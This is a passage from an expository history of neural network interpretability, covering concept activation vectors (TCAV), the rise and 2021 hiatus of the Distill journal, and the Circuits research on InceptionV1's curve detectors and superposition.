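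Researchers have begun to automate part of that interpretation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. AI agents examined pictures of each feature and rated it from 0 (real evidence of the condition) to 10 (a misleading cue). Their instructions listed chest drains, wires and image borders among the misleading cues. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain and still miss patients who don't have one yet.

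## 2017 to 2020: concept-based work at Google Brain and the departures for OpenAI

People using an activation atlas have to recognize and name what a network has learned. In 2017 another group at Google Brain started from concepts that people could already name, such as stripes, and measured whether those concepts affected the network's output. Been Kim led this work with Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas, Justin Gilmer and others. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They posted a first version of the paper in November 2017.

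Like Olah and Satyanarayan, they were dissatisfied with saliency maps. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), scores for single pixels can't show whether the concept "human" mattered to a prediction, whether "glass" or "paper" did, or which mattered more.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

The method has five steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures for comparison.
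2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by these activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing toward the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each photograph of a class, such as "zebra", compute how fast the class's logit changes as the activations move in the direction of *v*.
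5. Report the share of photographs for which the logit rises.

If *a* stands for the layer's activations for photograph x, and *s* for the class's logit as a function of them, the rate in the fourth step is:

*S*(x) = lim (ε → 0) [*s*(*a* + ε*v*) − *s*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*s*(*a*) · *v*

The TCAV score is the number of class photographs with *S*(x) > 0, divided by the number of class photographs.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, every striped picture gives the activations (5, 4), and every random picture gives (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), so the vector perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length 1, is *v* = (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs might then give these results:

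| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | *S*(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.28 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score does not depend on the size of the effect, so photograph 3 counts as much as photograph 1.

In mixed5b, the last block of InceptionV1, the formula gives any single concept vector a score of exactly 0 or 1. This is because only a weighted sum separates the block's averaged channels from the logits, so the gradient is the same for every photograph.

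### Ruling out meaningless vectors

The third step always produces a vector, even if the "concept" pictures have nothing in common. The vector has one entry for each neuron in the layer, more than 100,000 in mixed4d. With so many numbers per picture, a linear classifier can almost always separate two small sets of pictures.

Kim and colleagues therefore trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time, and tested whether the scores differed consistently from 0.5. A meaningless vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so its scores should average about 0.5.

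For "zebra", the concept "dotted" got a high score in some layers, including mixed4a, but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, those for "striped" were consistently the most important.

The classifiers' accuracy on held-out pictures also roughly indicates where the network represents a concept. Colors were easy to separate in every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. This fits the progression the 2017 optimized images suggested.

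As another check, Kim and colleagues sorted photographs by similarity to a concept vector, for example pictures of doctors by similarity to "lab coat". They also ran DeepDream on the vectors to see which patterns activated them.

### Results on InceptionV1 and on an eye disease

Kim and colleagues returned to the 2015 images of dumbbells with arms. They collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. In the 2015 post, the evidence for this link was a few generated images, while TCAV measured it over photographs of dumbbells. Like those images, the TCAV score shows the effect of more evidence of arms but doesn't show what happens when there is none.

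The method also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognize gender.

In these cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so Kim and colleagues built a test where they could estimate it. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. For one network the caption always named the class, and for the others they replaced different shares of the captions with random words. They tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture itself.

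All four networks recognized cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" followed both patterns closely.

Kim and colleagues also showed saliency maps for some of these networks to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against relying on saliency maps alone, but the participants didn't see TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't compare how well people understand the two methods.

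The paper's medical example is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. TCAV thus suggested why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which accuracy figures alone would not have shown. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

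### Whether stripes matter for "zebra"

Researchers who start from the network's units don't have to decide in advance what to look for. For the zebra question, they would use the 2018 interfaces to find the channels that contributed most to "zebra" in one photograph, then check whether the optimized images for those channels contain stripes.

But this answer covers only one photograph and depends on someone recognizing the stripes. It can also miss stripes if the evidence is spread over many channels that each contribute a little. TCAV can combine those channels because its vector gives a weight to every neuron in the layer, and it provides one number for the whole class.

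Attribution estimates how much the detected features contributed to a score, while TCAV estimates how more of a concept would change the score, even in a photograph that contains none of it. They differ because attribution multiplies the gradient by the activation and TCAV does not. In the earlier puppy and kitten example, the inactive cat-fur neuron had zero attribution to "Labrador retriever", but the rate *S*(x) would be −0.4, because adding cat fur would lower the score.

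TCAV's main weakness is that it only tests concepts that somebody has thought of. The activation atlas revealed a connection between "scuba diver" and steam locomotives, but few people studying "scuba diver" would have collected pictures of locomotives. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also describe a useful feature they had not anticipated, in units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other.

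The choice of pictures also matters. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may point partly toward fabric, and the score would reflect both stripes and fabric. Comparing striped pictures with dotted and zigzagged ones instead of random ones can reduce this problem, but the result then depends on which patterns the researchers chose for comparison.

The methods work well together because they have different weaknesses. Researchers can use optimized images to find a concept worth testing and then use TCAV to measure its effect on a whole class, as they did with the dumbbells.

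### Shared code and advice

The two groups helped each other. *Feature Visualization* thanks Kim, Wattenberg and Viégas for their comments. Kim and colleagues in turn thanked Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert for the DeepDream code, and Olah for sharing early work on attribution to channels. They also used InceptionV1 for most of their experiments.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cited TCAV, which attributed outputs to learned combinations of channels, as similar work done at the same time. Gilmer, a co-author of the TCAV paper, was Distill's acting editor for the article.

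Kim and Gilmer also co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so testing the tools themselves was a regular part of their work.

### The moves to OpenAI

Olah's website lists positions at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic without dates, but publications help date the move to OpenAI. Olah announced Lucid for Google in March 2018. A year later, Olah and Schubert wrote OpenAI's post on activation atlases, in which they thanked "our co-authors at Google", Carter, Armstrong and Johnson. Olah and Schubert had therefore moved to OpenAI by March 2019.

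The atlas was a joint project of Google and OpenAI. Carter, at Google, ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the article. The article credits Johnson with inspiring the original idea. Olah, at OpenAI, contributed to the method and the writing, and Schubert, also at OpenAI, analyzed the pasted patches. Both companies announced the work on March 6, 2019, or soon after, and OpenAI presented it as an example of companies working together on safety-relevant research.

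*Zoom In*, published on March 10, 2020, also lists Carter at OpenAI, alongside Olah, Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. That affiliation may have been brief, since the slides for Olah's talk later that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, list Carter among "friends at other orgs".

Mordvintsev stayed at Google, and an undated biography, Kate Vass Galerie's *Alexander Mordvintsev*, lists Google Research as the current employer. According to Mordvintsev's website, an interest in how living things organize themselves led to work on neural cellular automata, in which many identical cells follow a learned rule and together form a pattern. Kim also stayed, and later co-wrote a study of whether optimized images reflect how networks process ordinary photographs. According to the Bau Lab website, Wattenberg had a laboratory at Harvard by 2021, when David Bau, who had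 co-written *Network Dissection*, joined it as a postdoctoral fellow.

Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and was leading its interpretability research in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

### From what a unit detects to how weights compute it

In 2018, while moving between companies, Olah began to shift his focus to how units produce their responses, which he tried to explain using the weights that connect them to units in the previous layer. Goh and then Cammarata extended this work at OpenAI to larger groups of connected units, which the team called circuits.

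Olah compared interpreting a network's weights to reading a computer program without variable names. Beyond the first layer, researchers can't interpret a weight without knowing what the units it connects detect. The car detector in OpenAI's Microscope example, for instance, might have weights of 0.9 and 0.6 from two units in the previous block. If optimized images show that the first unit responds to wheels and the second to windows, then the detector is treating wheels and windows together as evidence for a car.

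Feature visualization therefore became a step toward another goal. The team used optimized images as names for units, much as in the 2018 semantic dictionaries, because a small picture is easier to remember than a label such as 4b:409. They also kept comparing these pictures with dataset examples. The photographs suggested that unit 409 in mixed4b detected dog heads, but the unit might have responded only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found on heads. The optimized image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which supported the interpretation that the unit detected whole heads.

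The team also kept using InceptionV1 and Lucid and kept publishing in Distill. *Zoom In* credits Mordvintsev's early explorations with starting the lines of research the team was still pursuing.

Their standard of evidence changed more. Optimized images became one of seven kinds of evidence for what a unit detects, and three of the seven came from the weights. Olah and colleagues noted that some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by benchmarks and others by user studies. Kim's group had done both, with the captioned pictures and the 50 participants. Olah and colleagues instead wanted to study networks as a natural science would, by making falsifiable claims about them. If a circuit works as described, a researcher should be able to edit its weights and predict what will change. An optimized image alone doesn't allow such a precise prediction. However, each claim about a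 circuit covers only a tiny part of the network, whereas a TCAV score describes how a concept affects a whole class.

Units with several meanings were still a problem for the new approach. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which researchers can't examine separately. Olah and colleagues therefore defined a feature as a direction in activation space, as the 2017 article had suggested. A concept activation vector is also a direction, but Kim's group found theirs using labeled pictures. The circuits team needed directions for features that nobody had named yet, and in 2020 they still relied mostly on individual neurons.

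## 2016 to 2021: the Distill journal and why it stopped

Most of the Google group's work on feature visualization appeared in Distill, a journal that Olah and Carter created for research that did not fit into a conventional paper. Its editors stopped it in 2021 after concluding that running a journal was a poor way to support such work.

### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) applied the programming idea of "technical debt", shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later, to science. Researchers publish results quickly and seldom return to explain them well, so every newcomer has to struggle through the same obscure papers. Olah and Carter called the effort of explaining and understanding ideas "interpretive labor", and defined research debt as the buildup of this labor left undone.

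An author writes an explanation once, but every reader has to work through it. If the author spends 10 hours explaining a result and 100 readers need 5 hours each, the total is 510 hours. If the author spends 50 hours and each reader needs only 2, the total falls to 250, but the author has worked 40 hours longer for other people's benefit.

In Olah and Carter's experience, many researchers wanted to write explanations but could not build a career on it, because colleagues did not regard explanations as real research. The two did not think researchers were obscure on purpose. They also did not think less skilled writers could take over the job, since refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it.

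Olah (2017) described the same problem in personal terms on a blog whose articles people had read more than two million times. Most of the articles had taken 50 to 200 hours to write, yet the work often felt "illegitimate". A blog also gives most of the credit to its owner, which discourages collaborators, while a journal would be neutral ground.

The theory behind Distill was therefore that if a journal, an established kind of institution, published explanations and interactive articles, researchers could list them as publications when they applied for jobs or promotions. They would no longer need to write what Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* calls "proxy papers", conventional papers written only to get credit for something else.

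### The launch and the prize

Distill began informally in September 2016 with an article by Olah and Carter on neural networks that use attention. Three more articles appeared by the end of that year, including *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Carter and Olah (2017) announced the official launch on Google's research blog on March 20, 2017. They called Distill "an independent organization" and listed its partners as OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

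The partners published their own posts that day. Nielsen (2017), a research fellow at YC Research, hoped that readers could one day change a model inside an article and test their own hypotheses. Distill had registered with the systems that libraries and journals use to identify publications, so that its articles would appear in Google Scholar and count toward an author's record.

The steering committee included Michael Nielsen, Ian Goodfellow, Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017) and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017). Packt's *Google Distill* also mentions Mike Bostock, who created the visualization library D3, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the New York Times.

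The launch included a prize, legally separate from the journal, for clear explanations of machine learning published anywhere. Distill's prize page gives the endowment as $125,000 and the expected size of each prize as $10,000. The money came from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains that a culture of fully understanding how machine learning systems work could make undesirable side effects less likely.

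Two days after the launch, Mullenbach (2017), in *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, welcomed the journal but worried that most university groups, unlike companies, could not afford to hire people to explain and visualize research for it. Better tools would make the web pages easier to build, but someone would still have to find time to think of good analogies.

### How an article was made and reviewed

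Distill articles were web pages that authors built with a free template. The simplest article in Distill's guide is a single file with one line that loads the journal's styling. Because the pages could run code, a figure could contain a working model. In one article on handwriting, readers could enter their own examples and watch the network's activations change.

Distill's editors considered interactive figures part of the research. Their favorite example was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique that carries some of an optimizer's previous movement into its next step. While turning his mental picture of the problem into an interactive diagram, Goh discovered an effect of momentum that his mental picture had not included.

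Some articles, including the interpretability articles that used Lucid, also linked their figures to notebooks that reproduced them in the browser. The editors wanted readers to be able to move gradually from reading to playing with a diagram, then to running its code, and finally to trying a new experiment.

Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track changes to it. The system automatically turned every draft into a web page at a password-protected address, which authors could share with colleagues. Under Distill's submission rules, review had three stages:

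1. An editor decided whether the article suited the journal, which took about one to four weeks.
2. Outside reviewers assessed it for about one to three months. They posted their comments in the repository's issue tracker, a tool that programmers normally use to report bugs.
3. After publication, readers could raise further issues. If the author ignored a serious one, the journal could display it in the article's margin.

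Reviewers judged whether an article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated, and whether it was honest about its weaknesses. When the journal accepted an article, it made the whole repository public, including the reviews. If an article was not published, its authors decided whether to share its repository. Outsiders could therefore check how strictly reviewers had treated accepted articles, but usually could not compare them with rejected ones.

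### Readers, citations and editors' hours

In an August update, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and 2.9 million views for 12 papers. The papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair because a small journal can more easily publish only influential papers. An average over 12 papers can also depend heavily on one or two of them.

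More than 6,000 people had opened the notebooks, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles containing them, which implies roughly 200,000 readers. That is a small share, but 6,000 is still a large number of people to open the code behind a research paper. The count does not show how many ran their own experiments.

The editors also reported problems. They were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs. Because few researchers could design such articles, the editors helped authors with diagrams and writing, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of the 100 or more that authors often spent. Some authors had waited a long time for a decision. The editors had also not yet awarded the prize, which had drawn 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long. They dropped this mentoring of authors from the official review process and hoped to recruit more editors.

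### The charge that Distill was a house journal

Two months before that update, the publishing executive Kent Anderson had criticized Distill on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Anderson found some of its methods interesting, especially the reviews on GitHub, but suspected it was really a Google house journal. Google owned the web domain, there seemed to be no record of Distill as a separate legal entity, and the editors had not answered Anderson's emails. Anderson also speculated that Google avoided claiming the journal to escape a publisher's legal duties, but had only circumstantial evidence.

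By Anderson's count, 21 of the 26 authors worked at Google and 12 had been editors. Anderson apparently counted a person once for every article, because the count names only three editors: Olah with six articles, Carter with five and Satyanarayan with one. Distill lists 28 authorships by 15 people for the ten articles published by then, and the three editors account for 12 of those authorships.

Anderson's objection does not depend on this error. The article count strengthens it, since Olah or Carter had co-written seven of the ten. Satyanarayan joined the editors in May 2018, two months after publishing in the journal.

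The editors replied in their August update that conflicts of interest were typical of a young field in which many people know one another, and that a larger editorial team would reduce them. When an editor submitted an article, the journal would appoint an outside researcher as acting editor and make that person's name public. The acting editor had to be "at arm's length" from the authors. This kept editors from judging their own work, but the editor's colleagues at the journal still chose who would judge it. Gilmer, who was acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* before the new rule, worked at Google Brain, as did most of the paper's authors.

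The journal became less dependent on its first editors. Between the August 2018 update and the hiatus, it added 16 articles and article series to its list, 5 of them co-written by Olah, Carter or Satyanarayan. Other authors had also become editors by then, so this count does not include every conflict of interest.

In 2021 the editors instead defended their own articles as some of the journal's most valuable, since each had taken immense effort and few other people wanted to do such work. They had held back several others that they thought would have helped readers, only because publishing them might look corrupt, and they saw this as a reason to question the journal format. That may be a good reason to publish elsewhere, but it does not answer Anderson's point that readers need an independent judgment of the work.

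### The hiatus of July 2021

On July 2, 2021, the editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement. Seventeen months earlier, Greydanus had praised Distill in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) for repaying research debt in a field where many papers were badly written, quickly outdated or wrong.

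Distill (2021) gave up the founding theory for two reasons. First, journal status seemed to make little difference to how institutions treated unusual work. Open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. Second, the main obstacle for authors was that an article took so much effort and required a rare combination of scientific and design skills. Mullenbach had raised a similar concern in 2017. The second reason has better support because the editors had counted the hours the work took, whereas the first rests on their impressions, as the statement contains no data on hiring or promotion.

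Mentoring had remained a problem despite the 2018 change. The editors had spent more than 50 hours helping with some early articles, about as long as writing a short article themselves would have taken. Their advice often came too late, after the author had settled the article's basic structure. Mentoring also put them in an awkward position, because they championed an author for weeks and then had to accept or reject the article. Some authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward but would have made them judges of their own work.

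The editors blamed these conflicting goals, and standards they could not meet, for burnout among several volunteers. Reviews had become slow, and they feared that a weaker Distill would waste authors' time and discourage others from starting something better. They considered handing the journal to new people but wanted to preserve its unusual character.

### Whether authors can do without a journal

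The editors recommended that most authors publish their own work, either on separate websites or on a future server for interactive papers. David Ha and others had already used the Distill template to publish an article on its own website so that it would not appear to belong to one author's blog. The editors noted that arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post their papers, accepted only PDFs. It has since added web versions (Frankston, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024).

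Self-publication is fast and allows any format. But the editors acknowledged that journal review can do several useful things, and their proposal replaces some much better than others.

The editors doubted that review catches many errors, and argued that reviewers should concentrate on important or disputed papers. They had seen this approach work when Distill published six comments on one much-debated paper, with the authors' replies. Reviewers had put far more effort into that discussion than into routine reviews. But Distill had organized the discussion, so the example also supports having a journal.

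A case from 2026 supports both sides. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, published a blog post in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code for a paper that had passed the conference's review the year before. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the paper's claims. A targeted check had found a problem that ordinary review missed, but the check was itself published in a venue with reviewers.

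Review also saves readers time by filtering out papers that are not worth reading. The editors suggested that forms of review separate from publishers might develop, but did not describe one that would filter papers in this way.

The editors pointed out that many authors already ask colleagues for comments, which often arrive faster and help more than formal reviews. This works for authors at a large laboratory, but it is least useful to the junior researchers the editors had in mind, who have no such colleagues to ask.

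Journal review can force competing groups to respond to one another's criticism, but authors who choose their own reviewers will probably choose people they know.

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. This can protect unknown authors from prejudice, but it is not possible in informal review among colleagues. The editors suspected that journals do not achieve much fairness through double-blind review, but offered no evidence and no replacement.

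The case for self-publication is therefore strongest for established researchers with good colleagues and an existing audience, such as most of Distill's editors. It is much weaker for newcomers, whom the journal was meant to help.

### What replaced Distill

Two articles on graph neural networks came out after the announcement, because the hiatus did not affect papers already under review. The hiatus became indefinite. In July 2026 the website was still online but no longer accepted submissions.

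Others kept using Distill's design. *Bringing paper to life*, a template for interactive articles hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face, credits Distill as its inspiration. *A more open process*, the ICLR conference's guide for blog post authors, uses a page layout named "distill" and has authors submit their posts through GitHub.

ICLR started its blog track in 2022. Its organizers argue, much as Distill's did in 2017, that few researchers write good explanations because blog posts earn less recognition than papers, so they offer double-blind review and a place in the conference program. But in their call for posts, they reject Distill's production standard and cite the "100+ hours" as something to avoid. They also forbid authors from using posts to advertise their own or their laboratory's earlier publications.

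ICLR's blogpost track received 96 submissions and accepted 48 for 2025, according to *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. Distill published about 30 articles and series in total. The comparison suggests that Distill's demands on authors and editors kept its output low. It does not show whether academic credit matters, because ICLR lowered the effort and offered recognition at the same time.

Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, still saw no real successor to Distill. Each Distill article had needed a subject expert, a visualization expert and a web developer, and the small team had not made its methods easy enough to copy. Oderinwale proposed diagrams that authors could reuse in their own papers, much as programmers reuse code, but expected few academics to contribute while their careers depended on other work. Seven months later, the peer-reviewed journal TMLR announced a web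 format with interactive figures and videos. The format removes the technical restriction Carter and Olah had complained about in 2017, but authors still have to make the interactive figures and videos themselves.

Distill's closest successor in interpretability is the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website run by Anthropic. It published its first paper in December 2021, lists Distill's series on circuits as its forerunner, and includes a tool for making interactive diagrams. The site was still active in June 2026, when *Circuits Updates* (2026) asked readers to treat its short reports like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In 2018, Distill's editors had worried that the journal's standards discouraged people from sharing such early results. The Thread makes sharing them easier, but it lacks the neutrality that Olah had wanted from a journal because it belongs to one company.

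## 2020 to 2026: InceptionV1 as the shared test case for circuits research

One of Distill's last large projects was the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles that began with *Zoom In* in March 2020. Most of the work was on InceptionV1, which was already six years old. The thread's experimental format combined short articles with comments by experts in neighboring fields. Anyone could join the discussion in a chat group, which had more than 600 members by January 2021.

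### Why researchers stayed with one network

The team had started using InceptionV1 because its units were unusually clear. In 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan could not explain why, but they hoped that finding the reason would help them design other networks that people could understand.

InceptionV1 was also convenient to share because its weights were public, as were the images of its units on OpenAI's *Microscope* website. When OpenAI announced the site, it called the networks on it "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in great detail. It also said that being able to look up units quickly had helped its team discover unexpected features.

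The third reason is that the results build on each other. Each unit researchers identify helps them interpret the weights of the units connected to it. If they switch to another network, they have to start again.

Biologists can apply findings from mice to people partly because the two species share ancestors. Separately trained networks don't, so studying one as a model organism is useful only if different networks learn similar things.

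### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues proposed that they do, as the last of three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in activation space, and people can study and understand it rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This claim is called universality.

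"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) called its three claims about neural networks speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

### The evidence for curve detectors

The team's most detailed case was a family of ten channels in mixed3b, which the articles call neurons. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover most orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues chose curves for *Curve Detectors* (2020) because they are slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers already agreed that networks detect. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input to trace every connection back to the pixels.

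Optimized images for these channels always showed curves, even with the diversity term. But an optimized image shows only what activates a channel most, so the team also examined how one channel, unit 379, responded to ordinary photographs.

Unit 379 was active in only 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team used attribution to find which mixed3a units had caused the response, then optimized images for that combination of units. The resulting images showed curves. The attribution is more reliable than in the 2018 interfaces because it spans only one block, although the team ignored a ReLU inside that block.

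Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images without a curve. Nearly all the images with high activations showed curves, but most of those with low activations, which are far more common, did not.

The team therefore weighted each response by its strength. For example, a unit might output 1 for each of 90 images without a curve and 20 for each of 10 images with one. Curves would then cause 10% of the responses but 69% of the total activation (200 of 290). For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation.

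The remaining 45% is a lot for a unit that supposedly detects only curves. Cammarata and colleagues explained it as noise and labeling errors, because attribution revealed faint curves in many images labeled as having none. They may be right, but the labels were supposed to be an independent check, and using attribution to correct them makes the check depend on what the team already believed about the units in mixed3a.

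Drawn curves gave clearer results, activating the channels up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. Changes in color or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the channels less, but activation rose as the team rounded the angles into arcs. When the team rotated photographs that activated one channel, that channel's response weakened and the channel for the next orientation responded more strongly.

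The drawings also showed that the channels were fragile. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

Each kind of evidence can mislead on its own. Unit 406 in mixed4a seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

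### How the network builds a curve detector

The other evidence comes from the weights. The network assembles curves over its first five layers:

| Layer | Units that lead to curve detectors |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Filters for an edge at one angle and an exact position |
| conv2d1 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and a swap of light and dark |
| conv2d2 | Line detectors and very small curve detectors |
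| mixed3a | Early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way |
| mixed3b | Full curve detectors, without this second response |

A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in mixed3a to each full curve detector in mixed3b. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights are arranged in a curve, so the full detector responds to small pieces of curve at each point along a larger one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points.

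Suppose a full detector checks three points, with a weight of 1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposite one. A matching arc activates the matching detector at all three points, for a total of 3. A line that touches the arc at one point might give 1. An arc that bends the other way gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0.

Curve detectors with different orientations have roughly the same pattern of weights, but rotated. The team called this equivariance. Olah estimated in 2021 that equivariance can make circuits in the early layers up to 50 times simpler to describe. Units in later layers use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

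### The handwritten replacement

As a further test, the team wrote a curve detector by hand. Olah chose all the weights, at first without looking at the trained ones. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues showed that the handwritten channels responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. With about 50,000 parameters, the curve circuit was the largest that anyone had reverse-engineered at the time.

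They also tested the handwritten curve channels inside InceptionV1. Setting the trained channels to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and substituting the handwritten ones recovered half of that loss.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals, calls this the most exciting result in the thread. Its author argues that replacing part of a network without loss would be stronger evidence than anything else known about neural networks, but doubts that recovering half the loss is enough. The sample was small, so some of the effect could be noise. Setting a channel to zero may also be unusually harmful, in which case even a crude imitation of its typical activations might recover half the loss.

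Researchers could test this last possibility by replacing each channel with its average activation. If that recovered just as much, the experiment would be weak evidence that the team had understood the algorithm. The handwritten version also worked only in grayscale, so a better one might recover more.

The same commentary suggests that curves may be among the easiest circuits to understand. The team had less detailed evidence for harder circuits. In one that spans four layers, separate groups of units detect dog heads facing left and right, and each group inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have just looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. When they described the circuit, they had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

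### Cars and superposition

The car detector from the Microscope example, unit 447 in mixed4c, responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, and also uses a car-body detector. The next block spreads the information about cars over several channels that mainly detect dogs and has no dedicated car detector.

The team named this superposition, meaning that a network stores a feature across many units that also have other uses. Suppose each of three units detects one breed of dog, and a car activates all three:

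| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Breed B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Breed C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit can detect cars by adding the three activations, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU. This gives 1 for a car and 0 for any single breed. Another can detect breed A by subtracting units 2 and 3 from unit 1 and applying ReLU, which gives 1 for breed A and 0 for a car. The three units therefore represent four features. The scheme fails if all three breeds appear at the same position, because the car detector would then output 1, but this rarely happens in photographs.

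Larger layers have much more room for this, because a layer with *n* channels can have at most *n* directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*.

In the car example, the network separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again, which suggests that units can have several meanings even when the network has managed to separate the concepts. The weights show the mixing but not the reason for it, which Olah and colleagues inferred was to save units for more important tasks.

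Superposition limited what the team could learn by studying neurons one at a time. Olah estimated in 2021 that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons. That was far more than for any other network, but many of the remaining neurons had no single meaning.

### Whether the findings apply to other networks

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their initial evidence for universality was anecdotal. They found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and the residual network ResNetV2-50. The same networks had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places.

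Some support also comes from biology. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), researchers had already found curve detectors in animals' visual cortex. InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. In an experiment similar to feature visualization on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective images was a round shape with lines sticking out. Cammarata and colleagues called this weak evidence.

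All these examples are simple shapes or textures, which nearly any system for recognizing objects might need. They provide little evidence about whether networks share more complex features, such as the dog-head circuit. Two units in different networks can also respond to the same photographs while detecting different features. For example, a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would usually be active together. A convincing test would have to show that the same weights connect the same features in several networks. Cammarata and colleagues planned a third article on curves that would compare models, but the thread ended without it.

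InceptionV1 may also be unrepresentative, since the team selected it for its clear units. *ESSI* (2026), which describes a way to search sparse autoencoder features, calls readable units like InceptionV1's early filters "the exception, not the norm". Even those filters are less tidy than those in many other networks, possibly because researchers trained InceptionV1 before better methods became common. Its parallel branches are also unusual. Experiments with human participants later compared its units with those of newer classifiers.

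Olah and colleagues thought their research could continue if universality failed, but that they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope these stopped changing every year. The evidence so far supports using InceptionV1 to develop methods and study simple visual features, but not assuming that its circuits for dogs or cars exist in other networks.

### The missing curve detectors

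Researchers later returned to InceptionV1 with a tool for untangling superposition. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + Σ *f*ᵢ(x) *d*ᵢ

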